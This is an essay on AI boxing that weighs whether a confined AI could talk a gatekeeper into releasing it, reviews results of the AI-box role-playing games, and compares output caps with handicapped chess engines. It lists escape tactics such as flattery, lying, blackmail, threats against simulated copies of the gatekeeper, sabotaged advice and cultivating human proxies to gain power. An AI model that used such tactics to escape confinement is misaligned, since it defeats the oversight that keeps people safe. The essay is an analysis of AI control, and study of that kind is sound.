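# Whether a confined AI could talk its way out: the comparison with handicapped chess and the limits of persuasion

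## The claim that a confined AI could talk its way out

AI boxing is the proposal to keep a powerful AI cut off from networks and machinery, so that it can affect the world only through what it tells people. LessWrong's *AI Boxing*, a reference entry on a web forum devoted largely to AI risk, lists two difficulties: stopping the AI from acting on the world, and stopping it from convincing someone to let it out. Locks, walls and disconnected cables deal with the first, but it is much less clear what would protect people against persuasion, or how much protection they need.

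A hypothetical laboratory has trained a model far more capable than any person and does not yet trust it. The model runs on a computer in a locked room, with a screen and a keyboard but no network cable or robot arm. Each morning an engineer goes in, types questions about a disease that has no treatment, and reads the replies. She may print them and give them to the laboratory's chemists. She is also authorized to connect the computer to the internet. The model may show her at most 500 words a day.

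The engineer is a gatekeeper, a person who talks to a boxed AI and can release it or act on its words. The 500-word limit is an output cap, which restricts how much the AI may say. A cap can also be set in messages, minutes or bits (a bit is the information in one yes-or-no choice). If its designers built the model only to answer questions, it is an oracle AI.

Two different things can go wrong in that room. The model might talk the engineer into plugging in the cable. This is release, a gatekeeper's knowing decision to give the AI access it lacked. Or she might leave the cable alone but carry a recipe to the chemists, and learn too late that it makes something other than medicine. In that case, the AI's advice causes harm without release. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, made the same distinction in 2002, in rules for a role-playing game in which one person plays the AI and another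 the gatekeeper. The AI player wins only if the gatekeeper voluntarily decides to let the AI go. Tricking the gatekeeper into typing "You are out" does not count. Nor does getting the gatekeeper to accept a blueprint for a nanomanufacturing device, though a real AI could use one to get loose. The restriction makes sense in a game about persuasion, but it leaves out a large part of the danger from a real AI.

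"Persuasion" needs a broad reading too. Instead of winning a fair argument, a boxed AI could flatter, lie, promise money, blackmail, or feign goodwill for months. One of the more speculative options listed on LessWrong is a threat to torture millions of conscious copies of the gatekeeper, all starting from the gatekeeper's present situation, so that the gatekeeper has reason to suspect being one of them. Superpersuasion means persuasion clearly beyond what the most persuasive humans achieve, and it includes all of these methods. Some people who find it absurd have only honest argument in mind. A related term, susceptibility, means how likely a given person is to comply with a given persuader under given conditions, so it varies with all three.

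### How the reader became the weak point

In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vinge (1993) credits the nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler with proposing that people could confine superhuman machines with rules or physical barriers, examine their results, and use those results safely. Vinge thought confinement "intrinsically impractical" and asked readers to imagine a person locked in a house, with only a thin data line to captors who think a million times more slowly. While the prisoner thinks for a year, the captors experience about 32 seconds. Vinge argued that over some years the prisoner could surely come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally bring freedom.

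The prisoner in this story never pleads. The captors ask for help and get it, and acting on the help opens the door. That makes it a story about advice at least as much as about persuasion. It also assumes a good deal. A captor who spends one minute typing a reply keeps the prisoner waiting nearly two years for it, so thinking fast gives plenty of time to plan and very little feedback on whether the plan suits these particular captors. (Vinge did regard mere speed as the weak form of superhuman intelligence. A dog's mind running very fast for a thousand years might never reach a human insight.)

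Yudkowsky's 2002 page opens with an imagined dialogue in which one speaker proposes confining an AI to sealed hardware with a single communications channel to the original programmers. The other replies that no amount of hardware security will help because "Humans are not secure", and the AI would make its listener want to let it out. The first speaker answers that a person can always say no, whatever the AI says.

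Others asked what a "leakproof" box would take. The purest design runs the AI inside a simulated world that people can only watch. Even that leaks, because whoever watches learns something and may act on it, and a box that nobody can look into is useless. The people who built the simulation can also open it. If the AI knew about them, it could work out from human psychology what they would most want to hear, such as a cure for a disease or a way to save people who will otherwise die this month. A leakproof box would therefore have to stop information from coming in as well as going out, with no conversation and no human texts. Present-day language models fail that condition from the start because they learn from enormous quantities of human writing.

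By this point few people in the debate thought a box was a complete answer, but they disagreed about how much it helped. According to LessWrong's entry, long-term boxing is unlikely to work. Armstrong (2013), writing on precautions for oracle AIs, was more moderate. Armstrong held that people remain vulnerable to traps, social engineering (manipulating people into breaking security) and simple dependence on the oracle, but that an oracle is still strictly safer than a general AI and its keepers can add many more layers of precaution.

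The leading AI systems of late 2026 are mostly not confined. They search the web, run programs and talk with enormous numbers of people. *Slightly super persuasion will do*, an essay on the LessWrong forum, points out that the big laboratories' models write code that runs nearly everywhere and reach almost a billion people through chat. An AI with that much access has easier ways to cause trouble than persuading one engineer. However, developers test some models in sandboxes without internet access, and some organisations run them on isolated networks. Even an AI with tools needs people for whatever its tools can't do, so it still matters how much an AI could achieve through words alone.

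### Three claims in one sentence

"An AI could talk its way out" can mean at least three things, and a defender and an opponent of the claim can easily argue about different ones.

- *The universal claim:* a sufficiently capable AI could move any person to do anything.
- *The gatekeeper claim:* it could move some gatekeeper to release it, given enough conversation.
- *The advice claim:* it could shift ordinary decisions enough to cause serious harm, without anybody releasing it.

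Yudkowsky's wording, that a transhuman AI can "take over a human mind through a text-only terminal", sounds like the universal claim, although "a human mind" could mean any mind or only some. Evidence for the universal claim would have to come from people who weren't chosen for being suggestible, who knew what was coming, and who still did things they had every reason to refuse. Even spectacular success with willing volunteers wouldn't be enough. Refuting the claim would logically take only one person and one act that the AI cannot bring about. But that person would have to hold out against the superhuman AI in question, and nobody can run that test yet.

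So the evidence on the universal claim is indirect. Some could come from measuring how often persuasion succeeds as the request moves further from what the listener already wants. If persuaders of very different skill all start to fail at about the same point, that suggests a limit that more skill won't overcome. If the best ones still succeed well beyond the point where others fail, there may be no limit nearby. A person's confidence that they could always say no is weak evidence, because it reflects only what they can imagine an AI saying. But asserting that the AI "would think of something" isn't evidence that it would succeed.

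The gatekeeper claim is far more modest, because it requires only that one person, out of however many get the chance, give way on a single act. If each conversation carries a 1% chance of release, the chance of at least one release over 100 independent conversations is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, even without superpersuasion. But independence is a generous assumption. A gatekeeper who refuses one day will probably refuse the next, and colleagues with the same training will tend to make the same decision, which lowers the figure, possibly by a lot.

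Relevant evidence for or against the gatekeeper claim would come from people with real authority to refuse, a clear warning, and something to lose. Cases where talk alone persuaded such people to give way would support the claim, even if the talker was human, since a more capable AI could presumably do the same. But a human talker may also have had a face, a friendship or some money to offer, and a case that depended on those would not count. Failures by human talkers would be weaker evidence, because the AI might be better. A long record of guards who almost never yield to motivated talkers would count against the claim, especially if they yield no more often as the talkers get more skilled. The claim also includes the condition "given enough conversation", so a result from a long exchange doesn't carry over to 500 words without further argument.

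The advice claim doesn't require the AI to change anyone's mind very much. The engineer in the locked room already wants a treatment, so the model only has to give an answer she believes. Experiments in which AI systems shift people's ordinary choices would support the claim, as would cases of people acting on answers they could not check or coming to depend on the system that gave them. The claim would lose support if such shifts were small or short-lived, or if chemists, auditors and colleagues reliably caught bad advice before it did harm. Some of this has little to do with persuasion, because a sabotaged recipe works on a reader who can't verify it, however strong-willed.

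*Slightly super persuasion will do* argues that an AI only modestly better than human persuaders could gain political power by choosing "a portfolio of human proxies", helping each of them towards power, and putting more effort behind the ones who make progress. Humans have taken over nations before, so the essay considers this possible. It also reports an opponent's objection that power is something like an efficient market, and that people, unlike software with a security hole, notice new tricks and push back. The essay replies that societies become unstable from time to time, and an AI can keep failing for years while it waits, as Lenin did. One commenter doubts the premise. Persuasion has long mattered for human reproduction, so human minds may already be good at it in a way they are not good at mathematics, and superhuman persuasion could arrive much later than superhuman proofs. The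 commenter concedes that language models already write good oral arguments for the US Supreme Court.

The proxy scheme has a more basic problem for a boxed AI. It needs many people to try it on, and an AI with a single gatekeeper has only one. That person could still matter a great deal, and the essay's first candidates are the heads of AI companies.

The universal claim could be false even if the other two are true. Proof that certain people would never open the box, whatever they heard, would refute the universal claim, but a different gatekeeper might still open it, and the chemists might still follow the recipe. It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake. A chatbot that nudges opinions on tax policy is evidence for the advice claim, but we can infer almost nothing from it about whether anyone would plug in the cable.

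### The comparison with chess

Sceptics have answered this claim by comparing a confined AI to a handicapped chess engine. An engine that plays far better than any human will lose to a mediocre player if it has only half its pieces, even though it understands the game as well as before. Similarly, an AI far better than any human at persuasion may fail if it can say only 500 words, even to a listener who isn't especially firm. The same AI would obviously get much further if it had legs and a gun.

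The general idea is that even complete superiority in intelligence cannot always make up for limits on the information a system has and the actions it can take. In chess, the stronger player can accept a similar handicap by giving odds, which means starting without one or more pieces, such as the queen in "queen odds". A confined AI is handicapped in both information and action, since it may know little about the person reading its messages and can act only through those messages.

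The argument is that results depend on both skill and means. In chess, no amount of skill can make up for enough missing pieces. A confined AI with a strict limit on its output has lost most of its means, so it may fail however clever it is.

The chess step is a factual claim about engines and human players of known strength, and playing games can settle it. The step from pieces to words is harder to check. It requires that a word limit weaken a persuader roughly as much as a missing piece weakens an engine, and that a gatekeeper resemble an opponent who is trying to win. If both hold, the comparison counts most against the gatekeeper claim, which allows the AI "enough conversation", because an output cap takes that conversation away.

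## The AI-box role-playing games, 2002 to 2024

People have been testing the gatekeeper claim since 2002 in a role-playing game that needs no superhuman AI. The two players type messages to each other until the gatekeeper lets the AI out or has refused for long enough to win.

The game began as a bet at the end of an imagined dialogue that Yudkowsky wrote in 2002. A character who believes an AI could talk its way out challenges a doubter to an experiment. The doubter may resolve beforehand to believe anything at all, and gets $10 if at least two hours of talk don't change their mind. Nathan Russell played the gatekeeper for $10 that March, and David McFadzean did so for $20 in July. Yudkowsky played the AI, and both gatekeepers let it out. Yudkowsky (2002), in *AI-Box Experiments*, then reported the games to a mailing list and proposed rules based on them. The two best-known results therefore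 predate the rules and came from a looser agreement.

### How a game works

The AI player promises to pay the gatekeeper a sum of money if the AI is still in the box at the end. They meet in a private chat channel and talk for at least two hours. The AI player can't lose before then except by conceding, and may continue afterwards if the gatekeeper is willing to stay.

Within the story, the AI player may lie, make threats and promise anything, but may not offer real bribes or make real threats. If the gatekeeper demands something no human player could supply, such as a cure for cancer, the AI player can type that it is providing the cure, and both players must treat the cure as genuine. The gatekeeper has to keep talking but may resist by any means, including using bad logic, stepping out of character, or typing "no" for two hours. The AI player wins only if the gatekeeper knowingly and voluntarily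 releases the AI.

One subscriber to the mailing list thought the rules were worthless because the AI player could cheat. Yudkowsky (2002), in *Re: AI-Box Experiments*, answered that the gatekeeper makes the final decision on whether anybody broke the rules, because the gatekeeper has to write to the list and say "I let the AI out". An AI player who cheats can't win without the gatekeeper's consent.

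Neither player may reveal anything except the outcome unless both agree. When another subscriber asked for the conversations, Yudkowsky refused in a second reply under the same heading. He said readers would look at whatever had worked and decide it wouldn't have worked on them.

### The known results

After 2002, people began offering Yudkowsky thousands of dollars if he could talk them into releasing the AI. He played against three of them, winning the first game and losing the next two. He then stopped because he disliked the person he became when he started to lose.

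The next player to attract much attention was Tuxedage, a LessWrong member who lost a first game as the AI in January 2013. *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*, posted that September, reports one win as gatekeeper and one as the AI. Tuxedage had also tightened the rules, because the original ones let a gatekeeper type "k" after every message while reading something else. Tuxedage lost two more games within weeks, and *AI Box Experiment Update #3* describes them at length. In October Tuxedage won again as the AI and announced the win in *All of Tuxedage's Comments + Replies*, but did not give a full account, having decided that the earlier reports gave away too much.

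By the end of the year, Tuxedage reported a record of three wins and three losses. The three wins seem to include the one as gatekeeper, because Tuxedage's reports describe only two wins as the AI.

*How To Win The AI Box Experiment (Sometimes)* (pinkgothic, 2015) is the one well-known exception to the secrecy. It includes the log of a win, published with the gatekeeper's consent, which shows a long, rather untidy conversation with no single decisive trick. *i played as ai in ai box and it was generally frustrating* describes a more ordinary experience, in which the person playing the AI felt stuck in a bureaucracy for two hours and twenty minutes and lost. Most recently, *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* (Datawitch, 2024) described giving way to a housemate. The two played from separate rooms, with no stake and no public announcement beforehand.

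| When | AI player | Money at stake | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| March and July 2002 | Yudkowsky | $10, then $20 | Two wins |
| After July 2002 | Yudkowsky | Thousands of dollars | One win, two losses |
| 2013 | Tuxedage | $750 for the gatekeeper in two of the losses | Three wins, three losses (one win apparently as gatekeeper) |
| 2015 | pinkgothic | None mentioned | One win |
| Undated | Author of *i played as ai in ai box* | None mentioned | One loss |
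| Reported 2024 | Datawitch's housemate | None | One win |

### What gatekeepers said afterwards

Datawitch had been certain of winning and spent the day before the game idly wondering what the other player would try. The game lasted about four hours. Afterwards Datawitch felt as though it had been "a social marathon", lay with their head on the desk for a while, and could hardly believe the result. Datawitch already thought that a superintelligence would get past any guard, but learned from the game that if a housemate could do this, another person probably could too.

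SoundLogic let Tuxedage out in September 2013. Asked in the comments whether the decision still seemed right, SoundLogic was unsure at first, then said no after more thought. SoundLogic described something like a phase, lasting quite a while, in which letting the AI out seemed right. If a real gatekeeper released an AI during such a phase, regretting it later would not help.

Even gatekeepers who won came away less confident. Alexei, who played Tuxedage later that month, had complained publicly that it wasn't hard to say no, and gave Tuxedage a 2% chance of winning. Alexei won, but reported coming close to losing a couple of times. The players had changed a rule so that the gatekeeper decided what was true in the imagined world, and Alexei thought the original rules would have meant defeat. The other winning gatekeeper, who remained anonymous, had put Tuxedage's chances below 1%, but afterwards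 guessed that Tuxedage would beat an average person 90% of the time, while Alexei guessed 80%.

Those numbers are strange because both gatekeepers had just won. But both had also paid $300 to play, and people like to feel that they got something for their money. Tuxedage wondered about this, and couldn't say whether the earlier success had come from skill or from luck, with "post-purchase rationalization" accounting for the praise. The debriefs are good evidence that some players found the conversations intense, though the gatekeeper in the frustrating game found it uninteresting, but they are poor evidence of how often anyone would give in.

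### The existence proof

Yudkowsky meant the games for people who favoured building an AI and keeping it boxed until it convinced its makers that it was friendly. He wanted to show them that they were wrong to feel sure they could hold out.

A human playing the AI has used text alone to persuade someone to open the box, even though that person was determined to keep it closed. This disproves the claim that no mind, however capable, could do so. A superhuman AI would presumably be at least as persuasive as a hobbyist, so we can't assume that it would fail.

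An argument of this form needs only one genuine case, so Yudkowsky's two later losses do not weaken it. If someone says that no one can pick a certain kind of lock, and a locksmith opens two, it hardly matters that the locksmith fails on the next three.

The games refute the general claim that no one could be persuaded. "No mind could persuade *me*" is a claim about one person, and it could be true of that person even if others are easily swayed. But the games undermine the usual reason for believing it, which is that no convincing message comes to mind. SoundLogic said before playing that the kind of argument that might work was impossible to imagine, and Datawitch couldn't imagine losing to anyone of roughly equal ability, but both opened the box. Alexei, who didn't open it, also concluded that being unable to think of a persuasive argument is a terrible way to estimate one's chance of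 being persuaded.

A sceptic who gave the AI player a 1% chance in each game should have given Yudkowsky a 1 in 10,000 chance of winning the first two (0.01 × 0.01). After seeing him win both, the sceptic has to revise some belief. They could conclude that people are easier to persuade than they had thought, or that these gatekeepers didn't much mind losing. Either would make the wins unsurprising, so the wins are evidence for both explanations and can't show which is right.

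### Did the gatekeepers want to win?

The programmer and cryptographer Finney (2002), also in *Re: AI-Box Experiments*, raised this within days of the first announcement. Finney found the games fascinating and would never have believed that two hours could change a firm commitment, but questioned how firm the commitment had been. The gatekeepers had said they were committed, but nobody knew why they wanted to keep the AI in or what they thought would happen if they let it out. Finney suggested that outsiders question the gatekeeper in public beforehand and offer reasons to stand firm, so that everyone could see what the AI player had to overcome.

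Tuxedage's gatekeepers stated their motives and predictions before playing, and Alexei's challenge was public. But they were not typical guards. Tuxedage chose the highest bidders from many volunteers, and they wanted to find out how anyone could lose. Someone who pays $300 out of curiosity may get more for the money by letting the AI out. Many of them also already believed that a real AI could talk its way out. Before playing, Alexei thought a real oracle AI would win 99% of the time. Tuxedage admitted that beating such people might not have changed anything, and had never played against an average person.

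Tuxedage had also assumed that gatekeepers would care more about learning something than about winning. The anonymous gatekeeper was ruthless, and Tuxedage lost, which fits Finney's suspicion fairly well. When a commenter later argued that any gatekeeper who was really trying would win easily, Tuxedage conceded that the two September losses partly supported this, but doubted that wanting to win mattered that much.

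The money at stake is a rough measure of how much a gatekeeper wants to win. In five of the known games the gatekeeper stood to lose hundreds or thousands of dollars, and the AI got out in one of them. That gatekeeper later wrote that they had played out of interest in the method and were indifferent to the money. The AI did much better in the games played for $20 or less, or for no money.

The sample is very small, so this pattern is only weak evidence against the existence proof. If money made no difference and Yudkowsky's three wins fell at random among his five games, both low-stakes games would still be wins 30% of the time, because three of the ten possible pairs of games contain only wins. The games also differed in ways other than money. Yudkowsky thought that his richer challengers were merely curious and didn't sincerely believe that even a superhuman AI would fail to persuade them.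 Alexei played under the altered rule. The anonymous gatekeeper had read Tuxedage's earlier reports and said that they probably made the difference. The results are therefore consistent with real stakes protecting people, but also with a few unlucky games against better-prepared opponents.

Some gatekeepers may have been persuaded only to *say* that they had let the AI out, as a commenter on Datawitch's report suggested, perhaps for a secret payment or to make people take AI risk more seriously. Datawitch denied fudging anything, and in at least two of Tuxedage's games an outside reader checked the log and confirmed that the players had kept to the rules. Fabrication is therefore unlikely in those games, but the logs can't show how badly the gatekeeper wanted to win.

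### Secrecy, and knowing it is a game

Publishing the conversations would settle some of this. A commenter in a discussion with Tuxedage rejected Yudkowsky's reason for secrecy, arguing that even readers too proud to admit a message would work on them could easily admit it would work on someone else. The commenter thought that alone would be a good argument against relying on gatekeepers, and that boxing would look worse as people read more such messages.

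The first reader to comment on pinkgothic's 2015 account said, much as Yudkowsky had predicted, that someone worried about an unfriendly AI would never do what this gatekeeper did. But the same reader found it very convincing evidence that *somebody* would release a real AI. Others said the published log had moved them further than secret games had. A colleague of pinkgothic's who reviewed the session accepted it as a win, but noted that the players had agreed in advance that competent people had built the AI, which may have given the gatekeeper a reason to trust it. Readers cannot check for this kind of flaw when a game's log is unpublished.

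There is a better case for secrecy than the one about proud readers. Datawitch had said things in the game that weren't fit for publication, and thought that the conversation would have gone differently without privacy. A gatekeeper who expects an audience also has a reputation to protect, which is one more reason to keep the box shut. (Of course, a real gatekeeper in a laboratory might well have colleagues reading the log.)

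A deeper problem is that every gatekeeper knows there is no AI. Opening the box releases nothing, so a person might do it for a reason they would never act on if the danger were real. One of Datawitch's commenters asked what anyone could learn from the result about a person who believed a malign superintelligence was about to get loose, since the player obviously knew that none was.

Datawitch replied that the stakes are lower in the game but the gatekeeper's job is also much easier. The game lasts two hours, whereas a real gatekeeper might have to do the job full-time. The AI player isn't superintelligent and can get out only if the gatekeeper decides to release it. Datawitch didn't claim that these differences cancel out exactly, and called the wins "at least weak evidence" that a superintelligence could talk its way out.

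I think some differences between the game and a real confinement would make a real AI harder to resist, while others would make it easier. In the game, a promised cure is only a typed sentence, whereas a real AI might actually have one. But the game's rules also keep the gatekeeper in the conversation. A commenter on *i played as ai in ai box* said that the natural response to a real AI would often be to think about it overnight and ask some other smart people, which a laboratory could require.

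### Why the games give no usable rate

Leaving out Tuxedage's apparent win as gatekeeper, the table has 13 games, and the AI got out in seven of them, or 54%. Even on the most favorable assumptions, the usual 95% interval for the AI player's true win rate runs from about 25% to 81%. If the true rate were 25%, seven or more wins would turn up in only about 2.5% of such sets of 13 games, and seven or fewer would be equally rare if it were 81%.

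Those assumptions are that every game had the same chance of success, that the games were independent, and that the 13 are a fair sample of all games played. Two people between them played the AI in ten of the 13, for stakes ranging from nothing to thousands of dollars. The last assumption is the weakest, because nobody is surprised when a gatekeeper wins and so few people report it. Two commenters on Datawitch's report mentioned winning as gatekeepers, and one of them suggested that this lack of surprise could cause publication bias. Tuxedage had seen four or five published logs, all of gatekeeper wins, and thought AI wins were the exception among a great many games.

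If there were 40 unreported gatekeeper wins and no unreported losses, the AI's win rate would fall to seven in 53, or 13%, far below the bottom of the interval. Some AI wins may be missing too. *The AI Box Experiment*, a thread on a role-playing-game forum, mentions an early success by another player. A commenter on one of Tuxedage's reports recalled, from an "extremely fallible memory", a series of games in which every gatekeeper but one let the AI out. We don't know how many games were played in total, and we couldn't find out by collecting more reports of the same kind.

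A bet would be more informative. One of Datawitch's commenters offered to play gatekeeper and stake $10,000 against the AI player's $1,000, and predicted that no one would accept. An AI player who won more than one such game in 11 would make money on average. If good players really won half the time, they would make an average of $4,500 per game. Refusals wouldn't prove much, since few people can comfortably risk $1,000, and both Yudkowsky and Tuxedage found losing miserable. But a series of games on those terms would test motivated gatekeepers, which few of the recorded games have done.

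### Which claim the games bear on

The games bear mainly on the gatekeeper claim. The gatekeepers had complete authority to refuse and could hardly have had a clearer warning, but they usually had little to lose. A flat denial that text alone could ever bring such a person to a knowing release now looks hard to defend, unless all the winning games were shams. Whether it would happen to someone who believed the danger was real is still open. (Prison guards, whom one commenter mentioned, do have something to lose.)

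All of these games were long conversations. Tuxedage's two September losses ran to about 13,000 and 17,000 words. Even if the AI player typed only half of the shorter one, capping the AI at 500 words a day would have spread the game over 13 days, with a night's sleep between instalments. Yudkowsky proposed a version in which the gatekeeper can end the game after a single sentence, but had not played it.

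On the universal claim the games offer almost nothing either way, since the gatekeepers were volunteers and the persuaders were human.

The game does not test the advice claim, because the AI player wins only by being released. The AI player in *i played as ai in ai box* never got the gatekeeper to open the box. But in the story the gatekeeper gave the AI access to the medical databases of 500 hospitals and to live video from people's phones, and let nanobots it had designed into the atmosphere. The player remarked that in real life this would be much the same as being out, but recorded the game as a loss.

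## Chess engines that play without a queen or a rook

The role-playing games involved a handful of players whose skill nobody had measured. Chess has a rating scale, and people have played more than a million recorded games against a superhuman engine that started with pieces missing. So in chess we can measure how large a handicap has to be before skill stops making up for it.

### Piece values and ratings

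Chess players count material in points. A pawn is worth 1, a knight or a bishop 3, a rook 5 and a queen 9, so each side starts with 39. The king has no point value because a player can't give it up. These values are a rule of thumb, and they are somewhat wrong for handicap games.

Elo ratings measure how strong the players are. If player A has the rating Ra and player B has the rating Rb, then A's expected score per game is

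E = 1 / (1 + 10^((Rb − Ra)/400))

where a win counts 1 and a draw counts ½. Equal ratings give E = 0.5. A lead of 400 points gives about 0.91, which is ten points for A to every one for B, and each further 400 points multiplies that ratio by ten again. The formula also works in reverse. A player who scores E against someone has performed 400 × log₁₀(E/(1 − E)) points better than that opponent.

A casual player might have a rating of about 1100 on the scale used by FIDE, the international chess federation. A FIDE master needs 2300, an international master 2400 and a grandmaster 2500, and the best humans reach about 2850. Lichess, the free website that hosted most of the games below, has its own ratings, which are mostly higher than FIDE's and are separate for different speeds of play.

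### An amateur against Stockfish

In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, the blogger titotal wanted to know how much material Stockfish, one of the strongest chess engines, would have to give up before an ordinary player could beat it. The ordinary player was titotal, who had an estimated FIDE rating of about 1100, while Stockfish 14 had an estimated rating of 3549.

The rating difference is 2,449 points. Dividing by 400 gives 6.12, and 10^6.12 is about 1.3 million, so without a handicap titotal could expect to win about one game in 1.3 million. titotal thought the real chance was even lower, and that a win was about as likely to come from stumbling on a bug in the program as from outplaying it.

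Then titotal removed Stockfish's queen, played ten games and won nine. Under the Elo formula, a 90% score means performing 382 points better than the opponent (400 × log₁₀(9)). Removing the queen therefore turned a deficit of 2,449 points into a lead of 382, a change of about 2,800 points for this player against this engine.

titotal won by keeping every piece protected, watching for the standard traps, avoiding anything clever, and exchanging pieces whenever possible. Equal exchanges help whoever is ahead. At the start, titotal had 39 points of material to Stockfish's 30, an advantage of 30%. If both sides lose all their bishops and knights, the count is 27 to 18 and the advantage is 50%. Exchanges also leave Stockfish with fewer pieces to set traps with.

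| Missing from Stockfish's side | Material count | titotal's win rate | Value in rating points, by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queen | 39 to 30 | about 90% | about 2,800 |
| Two bishops | 39 to 33 | about 50% | about 2,450 |
| Rook | 39 to 34 | about 2% | about 1,800 |

The rook result surprised titotal, because a rook is nominally worth only one point less than two bishops. It took about 20 games to get a draw and another 30 to win. titotal attributed this to the rook starting the game shut in a corner and usually mattering only near the end. Until then the human is in effect playing Stockfish on equal terms, and has lost most of the lead by the time the extra rook comes out.

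We shouldn't rely on the exact figures. A true win rate anywhere from about 55% to over 99% could plausibly produce nine wins in ten games, so the queen could be worth anywhere from 2,500 to 3,500 points. titotal's own rating came from an online conversion, and nobody has played the millions of games needed to check the formula over such a wide gap.

The value of a piece also depends on who receives it. titotal quotes Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who has worked on chess engines for many years. Kaufman estimated that a knight was worth around 1,000 points when the weaker player was near international-master level, but only about 600 when Kaufman gave one to students. Among average eight-year-olds it might be worth 50, because they lose whole pieces by accident anyway. Using an extra queen also takes some skill, so titotal's father, a strong tournament player, could often give his young child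 a queen and still win.

titotal was answering Robert Miles, who had compared humanity fighting a superhuman AI to an amateur facing a grandmaster and concluded that "you just cannot expect to win against a superior opponent". An amateur can win, titotal replied, given an extra queen, and at some level of imbalance a task becomes too hard for any intelligence. titotal admitted that the games tell us very little about what would count as a queen in a real conflict, where secrets, new technology and betrayal all favour the cleverer side.

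*To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* reaches a similar conclusion by arithmetic alone. It values a pawn at about 200 rating points, so losing a queen should lower AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-taught chess program, from about 3500 to about 1500. A grandmaster rated 2500 should then "reliably crush" it. The Elo formula would give the grandmaster 99.7% of the points.

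### The wrong engine for the job

Chess players who read titotal's account objected that Stockfish is the wrong engine for this test. Its search looks for the move with the best outcome against the best replies, which works well from an equal position. But when one side is a queen down, every move loses against the best replies, and the search doesn't favor lines in which a human would probably go wrong. Stockfish's developers also hadn't tuned it on games that start so unevenly.

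Kaufman (2024), in *GM Awonder Liang vs Leela Knight Odds Rapid match*, announced a handicap match on a chess-programming forum, and a reader asked why Stockfish couldn't play it. Another member, Uri Blass, answered that ordinary engines will give up a rook for nothing to avoid a checkmate that the opponent might never notice. His example came from a game by Kaissa, an early chess program. In that position, a quiet king move allows a hidden checkmate but offers a small practical chance of survival, at least against a human with limited time, while giving up the rook offers none.

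Strong humans who start behind do nearly the opposite. The grandmaster Aman Hambleton reportedly reached an online rating of about 2100 while giving up his queen for a pawn within the first few moves of every game. He complicated the position, avoided exchanges and let opponents run short of time. titotal had partly recognized the problem after the rook games, remarking that a grandmaster might do better than the engine by choosing traps to suit the opponent.

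The Stockfish games set a lower limit on what an engine can do without its queen. They couldn't show how much better an engine designed to beat fallible people from a losing position would do.

### Training an engine to play from behind

Volunteers have since built such an engine from Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program in the style of AlphaZero. Leela's neural network takes in a position and outputs a list of promising moves and an estimate of how the game will end. A search then tries out sequences of moves, spending more effort on the ones that turn out well. Each position in the search is called a node.

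The first change was a setting called contempt, which shifts the engine's estimates of winning, drawing and losing as if it were stronger than its opponent by a chosen number of rating points. Leela Chess Zero's *Update on playing with piece odds against Lc0 on Lichess*, from early 2024, lists a value of 450. With a high value, the engine rates complicated positions above simple ones, because they give a weaker opponent more ways to go wrong. The grandmaster Matthew Sadler found that playing the best moves matters much less in handicap chess than creating and maintaining tension. The engine often has to sacrifice a couple of pawns on top of the missing piece to get any chance of winning.

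Contempt made Leela formidable without a knight, but it was still weak without a queen. The Leela Chess Zero project estimated its strength at queen odds at about 1800 on the Lichess scale for rapid games (here, at least five minutes a side plus five seconds a move). That is not far from the 1500 that the arithmetic had predicted for AlphaZero, but it was still a big improvement on Stockfish. titotal, whose Lichess rapid rating was 1600, had scored 90% against Stockfish, while the formula predicts a score of 24% against this version of Leela.

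The next step was to train networks for particular handicaps. Kaufman, in *One million games by LeelaOddsBots*, says these were much stronger than contempt alone. The volunteers had Leela play with pieces missing against other networks that imitate human players. One well-known family of these, Maia, learned from human games to predict what people of a given rating would do. A contributor to the same discussion explained that because the two networks never swapped colours, Leela learned handicap play for one side and human play for the other, so its search could look for moves people are likely to miss. Since the volunteers started from a network that already played superbly, training took 100,000 to 500,000 games instead of the millions needed to start from nothing.

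Oddly, looking further ahead could still make Leela play worse. *Search-contempt* (Joshi, 2025) measured this at queen odds against a fixed opponent. With the ordinary search, Leela won 23% of its games at 100 nodes per move, 35% at 800 nodes, and only 25% at 20,000 nodes.

Suppose Leela has a trap that works if the opponent makes the natural reply and fails if the opponent finds a difficult one. In a short search, eight of the first ten visits might go to the natural reply and two to the difficult one. As the search continues, Leela evaluates the difficult reply as better for the opponent, and nearly all later visits go there. Leela then rates the trap as useless and rejects it, although most humans would have fallen for it.

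Joshi's remedy applies only to the opponent's turns. After a fixed number of visits, N, the search keeps sampling replies in the proportions it has reached. An action *a* that received n of those visits gets a share n/N of all later ones, however good or bad it proves to be. In the example, the natural reply would keep getting 80% of the visits. Leela still searches for its own best moves in the usual way, so a longer search doesn't make the simulated human a better player.

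With this change Leela won 37%, 58% and 82% of games at the same three node counts, so searching longer now helped. If we treat those percentages as scores, the improvement over the best ordinary setting is about 370 rating points, but Joshi puts the gain against humans online at about 150. Testing against an opponent that never changes presumably exaggerates the benefit.

### Matches against strong players

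Before these changes, engines had a modest record against grandmasters even when they played without only a knight. *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* (Marcogio9, 2024) gives the best earlier result at a comparable speed, which was the engine Komodo Dragon's 3 wins, 8 draws and 10 losses over three matches. The specialised Leela network then beat the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman by 14 wins to 2. The two scores, 33% and 83%, are 400 points apart by the rating formula. But this was one unofficial match against one opponent, and Kaufman later said Lenderman had started playing too fast after the first ten games.

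The clock column in the table below gives the minutes each human had for the whole game, followed by the seconds added per move. Leela generally moved in a second or two.

| When | Opponent | Leela's handicap | Clock | Leela's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reported November 2024 | Aleksandr Lenderman | Knight | 15+10 | 14 wins, 2 draws, 2 losses |
| January 2025 | Joel Benjamin | Knight | Classical (slow) | 1 win, 5 draws, 2 losses |
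| January 2025 | Fabiano Caruana | Knight | 3+2 | 8.5 to 0.5 |
| May 2025 | Hikaru Nakamura | Knight | 3+2 | 13 wins, 2 draws, 1 loss |
| Mid-2025 | Hikaru Nakamura | Rook | 3+2 | 7 wins, 5 draws, 2 losses |
| November 2025 | 17 players, FIDE 1900 to 2463 | Rook | 90+30 | 18 wins, 8 draws, 5 losses |
| March 2026 | Jeffery Xiong | Queen, in return for a knight | 3+1 | Lost 14 to 20 |

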